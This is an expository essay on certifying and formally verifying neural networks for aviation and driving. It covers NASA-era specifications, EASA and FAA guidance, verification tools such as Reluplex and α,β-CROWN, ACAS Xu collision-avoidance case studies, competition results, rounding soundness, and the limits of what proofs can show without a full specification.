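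Another test doubles and halves three of the most important coefficients. This is stronger evidence than a small average error because it shows how wrong the network can be before the pilot notices. But it does not cover every error the specification allows. If a coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, the permitted error of 15% of the range is 0.3. Where the true value is 0.1, the network could give 0.4, four times the true value, but the test would have tried only 0.05 and 0.2.

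NASA flew this network on an experimental aircraft in a limited range of conditions. Mackall and colleagues acknowledge that the specification contains only some of what NASA's class for manned flight vehicles would require.

### Broderick's phases and Rodvold's loops

Ron Broderick, a graduate student at Loyola Marymount University, had made a similar proposal five years earlier in *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation*. He took NASA's standard life cycle and asked what a neural network would change in each phase. Developers would use 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. They would look for outliers, small groups of examples with too much influence on the result, and inputs that duplicate one another.

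Broderick wanted the final tests to cover six characteristics:

- No circumstance in which the output could harm the pilot or aircraft
- An acceptable statistical error
- Proper sensitivity to the inputs
- A known boundary, with software that keeps inputs inside it
- Gradual loss of performance near the boundary
- Useful results when some inputs are missing or estimated

Tests can show everything on the list except that no harmful circumstance exists. Testers can measure an error or remove an input, but ruling out every harmful circumstance would need a proof or a limit outside the network.

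Broderick was also less sure than NASA's later authors about how much of the ordinary process would apply to neural networks. He considered tests of the code's internal workings inapplicable, because a network does nothing useful until it is trained, whereas Mackall and colleagues required them. The two positions are compatible, since Broderick was thinking of the trained behaviour and Mackall and colleagues were thinking of the program. In his general discussion, Broderick rejected the verification matrix, a table that matches each requirement with a test, for neural networks, but he required one in his programme for the F-15. He ended by recommending that somebody write an acceptance test plan for the F-15 controller, so his report describes a method without showing that it works.

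Rodvold's 1999 process model arranged development in nested loops. Developers train and test a network, change its structure and try again, documenting the requirements, the data, the training and the tests. This is closer to how people actually develop networks than a single pass through a list of phases, because nobody knows in advance which structure will work.

Development loops make test results weaker evidence. The network in the earlier example fails in 1% of its domain and has a 13% chance of passing 200 tests. If developers try 20 such networks, each with its own failing region, the chance that at least one passes is about 94%. They would pick that one, but its perfect test record would be mostly luck, and it would still have only a 13% chance of passing 200 fresh tests.

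Broderick's advice makes this worse. He passes on a guideline to stop training when the error on the test data begins to rise, so developers are using the test data to help choose the network. They then need another set of data that nobody has used for any decision.

### The industry's review in 2020

In 1999 Zakrzewski argued that reviewers could ignore a network's training. He later worked with engineers from companies such as Airbus, Boeing and Honeywell on the *AFE 87* project, which proposed that reviewers control the data and the training as well as the finished network.

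Redman and colleagues saw neural networks as breaking with ordinary development practice in two ways. Part of the specification is in the data, because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like, and reviewers can't trace a requirement through the design to the part that implements it. The group concluded that existing tools and processes could not be used to certify a safety-critical system containing a neural network.

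The proposed life cycle starts with written requirements, including those for performance and acceptable error. Developers then choose a type of model, train several structures, select one, remove unneeded neurons and test the result on new data. They turn it into code, install it on the aircraft's hardware and test it again with data reserved for that test. Data, requirements and candidate structures are all under configuration control, so nobody can change them without a record.

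The table compares the three schemes.

| | *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* | Mackall and colleagues | Redman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data kept back from training | 20%, for testing | A separate test set | One set for the trained model, another for the installed code |
| Tests of the code's internal paths | Not applicable | Required for each module | As existing aviation standards require |
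| Changes in service | A maintenance programme like the one for hardware | Check that a new installation has the same weights | Retrain on the ground and certify again |

The extra set of data guards against choosing a network that did well by luck, provided that developers use it only once, but it doesn't help if all the data have the same flaw. Redman and colleagues retell the story of a military network that learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. It did well on its test photographs but failed in the field, because all the enemy tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the friendly ones in sunshine. The story is doubtful, since the source they cite has "urban legend" in its title. The problem it illustrates is real, though, because dividing a flawed collection at random leaves the same flaw in every part.

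They therefore ask for data that represent both the problem and the conditions of use. Their criteria include no measure of how representative the data are, so a reviewer still has to judge whether, say, 500 photographs in fog are enough.

The comparison with "dead code" has a similar weakness. In ordinary software, developers remove code that isn't needed to meet any requirement. Redman and colleagues compare this to removing unneeded neurons, and note that developers can often remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance. But developers remove the neurons that contribute least to the outputs, so they may remove a neuron that matters only in rare conditions or keep one that causes a rare fault.

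Formal methods played a small part in the project members' thinking. The members reviewed techniques that prove, for some training examples, that no disturbance below a chosen size can change the network's classification. They found these techniques attractive for simple networks but doubted that they would scale to real problems. They also noted that the inventors gave no useful guidance on choosing the size.

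They put more trust in a run-time monitor, like the one Napolitano and colleagues designed for the F-15. Such a monitor has to detect a bad output in time, which is easy when a commanded bank angle is too steep but would be much harder when a camera system has missed another aircraft.

### Present guidance and standards

Aviation regulators have since adopted the same strategy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its version learning assurance. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. EASA's 2024 guidance extends the V to a W. The added strokes cover collecting data, training the model and verifying it, before developers implement the model on its final hardware and verify it again.

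The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in the same year. It distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that continue to learn. The roadmap plans future work and does not include a procedure for approving a product. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983/ED-324.

The status of all three in late 2026 is unconfirmed, including whether SAE and EUROCAE have published their standard and whether either regulator accepts it. Applicants can rely on a standard only if the regulator recognises it as a way to comply. It is also unconfirmed how much weight formal proof carries in the current texts, especially whether a proof can replace some of the required tests or only supplement them.

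The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a broader assessment. Its committee found that guidance had progressed, but that new standards, regulations and test methods were still needed. It judged that government measures alone could not meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. A technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, already described the difficulties of using AI in safety functions, but the companion specification with requirements and validation methods, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a draft.

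The committee also noted that the FAA usually becomes involved early in the development of a safety system, while the US road safety regulator more often becomes involved near the end. A regulator involved early can question the choice of training data while developers can still change it, but one involved late has to rely on the developers' records for evidence about the process.

Much of what the National Academies recommend goes beyond the development process. Manufacturers should demonstrate that a system is safe enough before it is widely used, instead of leaving investigators to find the faults after accidents. For a self-driving car, this could include something like a driving test in different light and weather. Since no test track can reproduce every condition, developers would also need detailed simulations and would use the track to check that the simulations match reality.

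The committee also wants checks to continue after deployment, because a model's performance can decline when its surroundings change. Companies would report crashes and near misses to an independent body, which would investigate the causes and require fixes in systems already in use. Experts would regularly revise and randomise the test scenarios so developers could not design a system merely to pass them.

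## From early bounds to automated proof

While aviation regulators turned to certifying the development process, computer scientists kept trying to prove properties of the finished network. Zakrzewski had derived his bounds by hand for one kind of network and one kind of requirement. Later researchers wanted a general tool that would take any network and specification and return either a proof that the network meets the specification or a counterexample, an input for which it doesn't.

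### A coarse copy of the network

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) presents a tool that checks whether a network's output stays between two limits for every input in the domain. The tool works on networks with one hidden layer of logistic neurons.

The tool relies on a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. Solvers handle straight lines much better than the logistic curve, so the tool covers the curve with a staircase of boxes. Each box is p wide and p/4 tall, because the slope of the curve never exceeds 1/4, the same limit that Zakrzewski used in his constants. With p = 0.5, the box for weighted sums between 1 and 1.5 covers outputs from 0.731 to 0.856, although the neuron's real output never exceeds 0.818 there. The resulting network over-approximates the real one, meaning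 that it allows every output the real network can give and some that it can't.

The tool then works in a loop:

1. Ask the solver for an input at which the coarse network's output could leave the limits.
2. If there is none, the real network is safe too, and the proof is finished.
3. If the solver finds one, run the real network on it. If the real output also leaves the limits, the network is unsafe.
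4. Otherwise the counterexample is false and exists only because the boxes are too big. Make p smaller and start again.

Computer scientists call this abstraction refinement. The coarse network is the abstraction, and each reduction of p refines it.

Pulina and Tacchella tested their verification tool on a network with three hidden neurons that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from six joint angles. In all 141 training examples, the position lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The network's root-mean-square error on unseen examples was only 2.4 cm, yet the tool found an input for which the output was more than 0.55 metres from zero. The tightest range the tool could prove was ±0.575 metres, and the proof took 11 rounds and about six seconds.

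Starting with small boxes would have been much slower. For the easier range of ±0.65 metres, the solver took 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5 and about 27 hours with p = 0.005. The loop saves most of this time by refining only when it finds a false counterexample.

False counterexamples were also useful for training. Pulina and Tacchella added one to the training data with the correct answer from a simulator, retrained the network, and then repeated the process with a second. The provable range shrank to ±0.355 metres. Adding random examples instead helped much less. But retraining on one more example could make a previously provable range unprovable.

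Later researchers used the same loop to shrink large networks. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* uses a smaller network as the coarse version, chosen so that any property proved for it also holds for the original. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022) applied the idea to convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*.

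### How a ReLU splits the problem

Much of the later work concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU outputs its weighted sum when it is on and 0 when it is off, so it is linear in either state. If the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a single linear formula, and linear programming quickly finds its largest output. Verification is difficult because the states depend on the input.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show this:

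y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), for a and b between 0 and 1

The simplest way to bound y is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range. Both a − b and b − a lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is sound but too high, because interval arithmetic allows a to be larger than b in one neuron and smaller in the other.

Splitting the problem on the sign of a − b removes the contradiction:

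- If a ≥ b, the first ReLU is on and the second gives 0. Then y = a − b, which is at most 1.
- If a < b, the first gives 0 and the second is on. Then y = b − a, which is also at most 1.

Every input falls into one of the two cases, so y never exceeds 1.

Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off combinations. That is far too many to check one by one, so a practical verifier has to rule out most of them in large groups.

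### Why no method is fast for every network

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that deciding whether any input breaks a specification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means that a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly, by running the network on it, but no known method finds counterexamples quickly in every case. A fast method for any one NP-complete problem would also solve all the others quickly.

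The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the clauses. If there are 50 clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total reach 50. A verifier that was fast for every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

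The inputs must be 0 or 1 for this to work, and the published proof has a gap at this point. It adds two ReLUs per input that are supposed to exclude values in between:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), where ε is a very small number

The specification requires this sum to lie between 0 and ε, but at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so the sum is 0 and 0.5 passes. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause counts as satisfied, even in a puzzle with no solution.

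With a = x and b = 1 − x, the network from the previous example outputs |2x − 1|, which equals 1 only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring that output to be 1 for every input forces each input to be true or false, so the conclusion still holds.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It means researchers shouldn't expect a verification method that is always fast, though a particular network may still be quick to verify.

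### Reluplex and collision avoidance

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. Simplex starts with trial values for the variables and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two variables, one for its weighted sum and one for its output, and allowed their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily during the search.

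Suppose a network with one input x, between 0 and 1, computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to know whether its output can be at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0. It raises the network's output to 0.5 by raising the first neuron's output to 0.5. That neuron's weighted sum is still 0, so Reluplex raises the sum to 0.5, which requires x = 0.5. The second neuron's sum then becomes −0.5, and its output correctly stays at 0. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. Reluplex found it without splitting a ReLU into two cases, which it does only after several attempts to repair the same ReLU have failed.

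The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports "clear of conflict" when no turn is needed. Developers had first stored the advice in a look-up table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained 45 networks to replace the table, which together took up less than 3 MB. In 1999, Zakrzewski already had in mind using a network as a compact replacement for a table.

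Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. According to Katz and colleagues, Pulina and Tacchella's approach had handled networks with at most 20 hidden neurons. Developers had already tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out an input that produces a wrong output.

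Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on only one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
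| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| The advice is consistent throughout a given region (four properties) | 1 for each | All proved | 89 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the last advice, the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

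The last violation exposed an input at which the network's output differed from the look-up table's. Developers had noticed the same discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations in the second row occurred because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks.

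Katz and colleagues proved separate statements about parts of the domain. These do not prove that the network and the table are equivalent, because the two could still differ wherever no statement applied. Zakrzewski's method would have bounded the difference over the whole domain, although its Lipschitz constants would have been very loose for six hidden layers.

### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

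The leading tools today work differently from Reluplex. They calculate bounds quickly and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose to settle it.

Bound propagation carries limits through the network layer by layer. Interval arithmetic is its crudest form. A better form keeps track of how each limit depends on the inputs. If a neuron's weighted sum z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of its ReLU never rises above the straight line from 0 at z = −1 to 1 at z = 1, so

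ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

Applying this to both neurons in the example gives

y ≤ (a − b + 1)/2 + (b − a + 1)/2 = 1

The a and b cancel, so the bound is exact without any splitting. Interval arithmetic could not cancel them because it had already replaced a − b and b − a with numbers.

Straight-line bounds are sometimes too loose. Suppose the network also adds a and b to its output. The lines then give y + a + b ≤ 1 + a + b, which can be as high as 3. If we split the problem into the cases a ≥ b and a < b, y + a + b equals 2a in the first and 2b in the second, so it never exceeds 2.

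| Method | Bound on y | Bound on y + a + b |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interval arithmetic | 2 | 4 |
| Straight-line bounds | 1 | 3 |
| Straight-line bounds after one split | 1 | 2 |
| True maximum | 1 | 2 |

Branch-and-bound organises the splitting:

1. Calculate a bound for the whole problem. If it meets the specification, stop.
2. Otherwise look for a counterexample by running the network on promising inputs.
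3. If none turns up, split the problem in two, either by fixing a ReLU as on or off or by dividing an input's range.
4. Repeat for each part, and discard any part whose bound meets the specification.

The tool stops at the first step if the specification is y + a + b ≤ 3.5, and needs one split if it is y + a + b ≤ 2. For a ReLU network the method is complete as well as sound, because the network is linear on any part of the domain where every ReLU has a fixed state, so its bound there is exact. Ideally, the tool discards most parts long before all their ReLUs are fixed. Zakrzewski's grid also divided the domain, but equally finely everywhere, whereas branch-and-bound makes fine divisions only where it needs them.

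α,β-CROWN, a tool developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, runs these calculations on graphics processors, which handle many parts at once. It adjusts the slopes of its straight lines to get the tightest bound, and it uses each split to tighten the bounds on the rest of the network.

The results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) show the value of splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, calculates straight-line bounds but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties in the ACAS Xu problems, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139.

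### Adversarial examples and a different question

In the 2010s, researchers found that a tiny change to a picture could make an image-recognition network give a different answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it, even though the network classified the original correctly.

This suggested a new property to prove, local robustness. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network for local robustness at five points. Around one point, Reluplex found an adversarial example with δ = 0.05 and proved that none exists with δ = 0.025. Around another, it proved robustness for δ = 0.01 in six seconds but needed about four hours for δ = 0.1.

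Zakrzewski's method worked only for tasks with a trusted reference. Local robustness partly avoids this limitation, because a person can label one picture and require the network to give the same answer for all pictures that look almost identical. Researchers could now state a precise requirement for image recognition and try to prove that a network met it.

The new question is also much narrower than Zakrzewski's, which covered the whole domain. Local robustness concerns only inputs near chosen ones, and it doesn't guarantee correct labels, since a network that labels every picture "dog" is locally robust everywhere. Katz and colleagues defined a global version that covers all inputs, but proving it requires comparing two copies of the network, and they managed this only for small networks.

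Robustness nevertheless became a common reason for verifying networks. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), for example, argues that developers should formally guarantee robustness before using networks in safety-critical applications, because networks are fragile to small changes. The early literature had based its case for verification on output limits, hazards and the requirements of DO-178B.

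### Whether the later field built on the earlier one

Pulina and Tacchella wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had investigated formal verification of this kind of machine learning before. Zakrzewski had filed his patent more than ten years earlier, and Thrun's validity-interval analysis was even older.

Their reference list helps explain the oversight. It includes the sceptics and the testers, but not the early proofs by Zakrzewski and Thrun. They cite a 2007 paper by Kurd, Kelly and Austin for the view that traditional analytical methods may fail to rule out hazardous outputs. They also cite work on sampling by Schumann and colleagues, which they dismiss as giving only a probabilistic guarantee.

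Katz and colleagues cite Pulina and Tacchella but none of the 1990s and 2000s work on certifying networks. Katz and colleagues took their technique from linear programming and from solvers for logic problems. Pulina and Tacchella had likewise taken theirs from methods, some dating from the 1970s, for analysing ordinary programs.

A 2016 blog post, *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, shows how a newcomer could miss the earlier methods. Its author started from the pessimistic 2003 survey by Taylor and colleagues, searched for newer work, and first found Pulina and Tacchella's paper, in the software verification literature. Zakrzewski had published in patents and at conferences on other subjects, where a software researcher was unlikely to look.

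Later researchers therefore seem to have rediscovered the main ideas rather than built on them. Thrun's method, which narrowed intervals and split a box when a proof failed, was already close to bound propagation with branch-and-bound. Later researchers added much better bounds and selective splitting of ReLUs, and they used faster hardware. In 2022, Sidrane and colleagues connected the two lines of work by applying newer proof methods to Zakrzewski's fuel gauge.

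### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual competition provides the best public comparison of verifiers. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools.

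The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again combined bound propagation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound.

Progress since Reluplex is clearest on the ACAS Xu networks. In 2017, proofs of the first property took 2.7 hours on average, and five checks timed out. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, each within a limit of 116 seconds. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement in the tools, because the newer ones ran on faster hardware and their developers had known these problems for years.

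Collins Aerospace, Zakrzewski's later employer, provided the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. The company gave regulatory approval as a reason for wanting high-assurance verification. Some of the properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range for given ranges of inputs, much like Zakrzewski's output bounds. Seven tools solved all 62 of these problems.

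Other groups of problems were much harder:

- For three traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly limited to −1 and 1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 problems. No tool proved robustness in any of the other nine.
- For two small vision transformers, it proved robustness for 123 of 200 pictures. These networks have only two or three layers.
- For image networks trained specifically to be easy to verify, it solved 38 of 60 problems, some of which the organisers had chosen because the tool had failed on them before.

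The third group also shows how much provable robustness reduces accuracy. One network classifies 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, and for 66.0% its answer is both correct and provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 reach only about 57% and 35%. Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each.

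Verification problems based on language test only the classifier, which is a small part of a language system. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a classifier with 128 hidden neurons then sorts the lists into two classes. For each sentence, the verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right class to every point in a box around the sentence's rewordings. The verifier found violations in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although the developers had trained the classifiers to be robust over such boxes.

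### Thousands of neurons or millions of parameters

Claims about how large a network verifiers can handle range from a few thousand neurons to many millions of parameters. They vary partly because they use different units. An ACAS Xu network, for example, has 300 neurons but about 13,000 parameters (weights and offsets). Most of the variation comes from the property being verified, as the competition results for α,β-CROWN show.

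| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Two conditions hold in every state within the allowed bounds | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One picture keeps its label when each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
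| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | One picture keeps its label under small changes | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image network | 138 million | about 150,000 | One picture keeps its label when between one and all of its pixel values change slightly | 18 of 18 |

("Solved" includes both proofs and counterexamples.)

The first two rows contain the smallest networks but the broadest statements. A safety certificate must hold in every state the controller can be in, while a robustness proof covers only small changes to one picture. For a picture with 3,072 input values, each allowed to change by up to 1/255, the proof covers at most about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of all possible inputs, and proofs for 200 pictures hardly increase that share. Verifiers can handle millions of parameters when proving robustness around single pictures, but for properties that cover a whole domain, the networks in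 these results have thousands of parameters and only a few inputs.

Even for the same kind of property, a network's size alone doesn't determine how hard it is to verify. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16 but proved harder, partly because attention involves calculations that are difficult to bound with straight lines. The contributors of the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems had removed the pictures that simple bound propagation could already verify, so the shares in the last column are not success rates for typical pictures.

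### When a verifier is wrong

A proof is unreliable if the program that produced it has a bug. The competition penalises a wrong answer 15 times as heavily as it rewards a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Their totals ranged from one, for α,β-CROWN and another tool, to 955, for an unfinished tool called Agate. These include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and Agate's developer blamed a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

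The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They accept a result of "proved" unless some tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the overall winner, but it solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. The transformer problems exclude most pictures with known adversarial examples, and their contributors warn that this set may not reveal unsound tools, so ACT's result on it is unconfirmed.

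Some tools also report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for the extremes, and reports that the property holds if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. It made only two errors in the main track, and its correct answers earned the same points as proven ones. An engineer who needs a guarantee therefore has to check how a tool reaches its answers as well as how often they are right.

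Two groups of problems test for such faults directly. For the first, the contributor builds networks from logic puzzles with known answers, much as the NP-completeness proof does. SuperSimple got 14 of the 100 problems in this group wrong. The second group contains counterexamples hidden so that ordinary searches are unlikely to find them.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, makes this kind of checking more important. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors. That is good evidence that its answers to those problems were correct, but a regulator would want more before relying on such a tool for a different network.

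### Rounding

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the result.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error at intervals and reset the calculation if it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

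Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where a verifier's bounds hold for the network's exact output, from practical soundness, where they hold for the rounded output that the installed system computes. To show the difference, they built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

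These networks were built to deceive. Rounding is a smaller concern for an ordinary network whose proven bound leaves a comfortable margin. But the attack matters when the network comes from an outside supplier, who could hide behaviour that appears only on the customer's hardware.

Checking the installed code directly would close the gap. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the usual file formats for networks leave out details such as number types and numerical optimisations. General software verifiers can account for these details but don't scale well to large networks, so developers have to go back to an idealised model or rely on tests.

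Rounding also complicates counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers required the input to satisfy the specification exactly and recalculated the output with fixed software. If the output missed the limits by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof.

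### Proofs that another program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but a claim that none exists is harder to check unless the verifier also outputs its proof.

For the specification y + a + b ≤ 2, the written proof would have two cases. If a ≥ b, the output is 2a, and a is at most 1. If a < b, the output is 2b, and b is at most 1. A checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic in each case is correct. It doesn't need any information about how the verifier found the split, so it can be a much smaller program. Engineers could then qualify the checker and accept proofs from a verifier that nobody has qualified, including one written by an AI assistant.

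Katz and colleagues listed such proofs as future work in 2017. Nine years later, Ladner and colleagues describe research on them as growing, but requiring them in the competition is still a longer-term goal. The proofs' length is one likely obstacle. For the first ACAS Xu property, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks, so a written proof could have tens of thousands of cases for each network.

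A checker that uses exact arithmetic can catch a rounding error in the verifier, but it can't establish that rounding in the flight computer keeps the output within the proven bound unless the proof describes the arithmetic that computer performs.

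## What a proof cannot say without a specification

A checker can confirm that every step of a proof is correct, but someone still has to decide whether the proof concerns the right property. A short argument sets out the difficulty:

1. A formal proof shows that a network meets a specification.
2. People often use networks for tasks that nobody can specify.
3. For those tasks, a proof covers only a substitute, meaning some related property that people can write down.

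This is a problem of validation, so a faster verifier doesn't solve it. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Taylor T. Johnson* (Johnson and Steffen), Taylor Johnson, a computer scientist who develops verifiers, lists the question of what an AI system should do as one of the practical obstacles in his field.

Formal verification needs a specification by definition. Testing needs less, because a person who can't define a pedestrian can still say whether a photograph shows one. Some networks, though not all, perform tasks that nobody can specify.

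| Network's task | What people can write down | What a proof can show | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing a table | The right output for every input | The network matches the table within a tolerance | Whether the table is right |
| Steering an aircraft away from others | Rules for single outputs, and a minimum distance between aircraft | The rules hold, or the aircraft stay apart in a model of flight | Whether the rules are enough, or the model is accurate |
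| Detecting pedestrians | Labels for pictures that people have seen | The label survives small changes to a picture | Whether the label is right for other pictures |

The argument fails in the easiest of the three cases, a network that replaces a table, because the table is a complete specification. Validation still matters, because the network inherits the table's errors.

### Collisions between verified advisories

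A property may be true of a network and still guarantee little about the system that uses it. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, and proved that 42 of its 45 networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Each proof covers only what one network advises at a single moment, and not how the aircraft responds, what the system advises a second later, or how it switches between networks depending on its previous advice.

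A hypothetical controller could repeat a cycle of turning the aircraft left for one second, right for two and left for one, all at the same rate. It always orders a turn, so it satisfies the property, but the aircraft only weaves along its original course. At 500 feet per second and a turn rate of 3 degrees per second, the aircraft never strays more than about 26 feet from that course.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the moving aircraft. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left. Their method works backwards:

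1. Divide all possible near collisions into small sets, according to the positions, speeds and headings of the aircraft. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep the states where the advice leads towards the near collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. If no set leads back that far, the rounded system is safe.
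5. If one does, replay the encounter without rounding. If the near collision disappears, make the grid finer and try again.

The method runs the networks without analysing their weights, so it works for networks of any size, provided they have few inputs. Bak and Tran round a network's inputs in order to check it, and they liken the result to a large look-up table. Zakrzewski had done the reverse, replacing a table with a network.

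They gave the system favourable conditions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed the advice instantly and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, they usually found an unsafe encounter in under a minute, and it remained unsafe when they replayed it without rounding.

In one encounter, the system ordered a turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get clear. In another, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system turned it back into danger. A third near collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right one, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network, and Bak and Tran consider this a likely cause.

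Random simulation found such cases much less easily. Among encounters at a constant altitude, about one in 88,000 was unsafe. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, a typical batch of 1.5 million encounters contained none. In those vertical cases, simulation found no near collision in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 964 feet per second.

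The developers' original test had also used 1.5 million simulations, with more realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors. It compared the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce the total while causing some near collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as in the second encounter.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the system's own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof, which took about 32 minutes, covers only the rounded system. They also checked for near collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could pass through the danger zone between checks. They say known techniques could cover the time in between.

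The proofs by Katz and colleagues remain true. The task can also be specified exactly in this case, as "stay at least 500 feet apart." But this requirement concerns the encounter, so a proof needs equations for the aircraft and assumptions about the intruder. Without such assumptions, no system could meet the requirement, because a faster aircraft that is trying to collide can always do so.

### A road user has no formula

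The argument is strongest for a pedestrian detector. Its input is a grid of pixel values, and nobody can write the condition "this picture contains a pedestrian" as a formula over those values. Local robustness is the usual substitute, but a locally robust detector can still miss a person in dark clothing.

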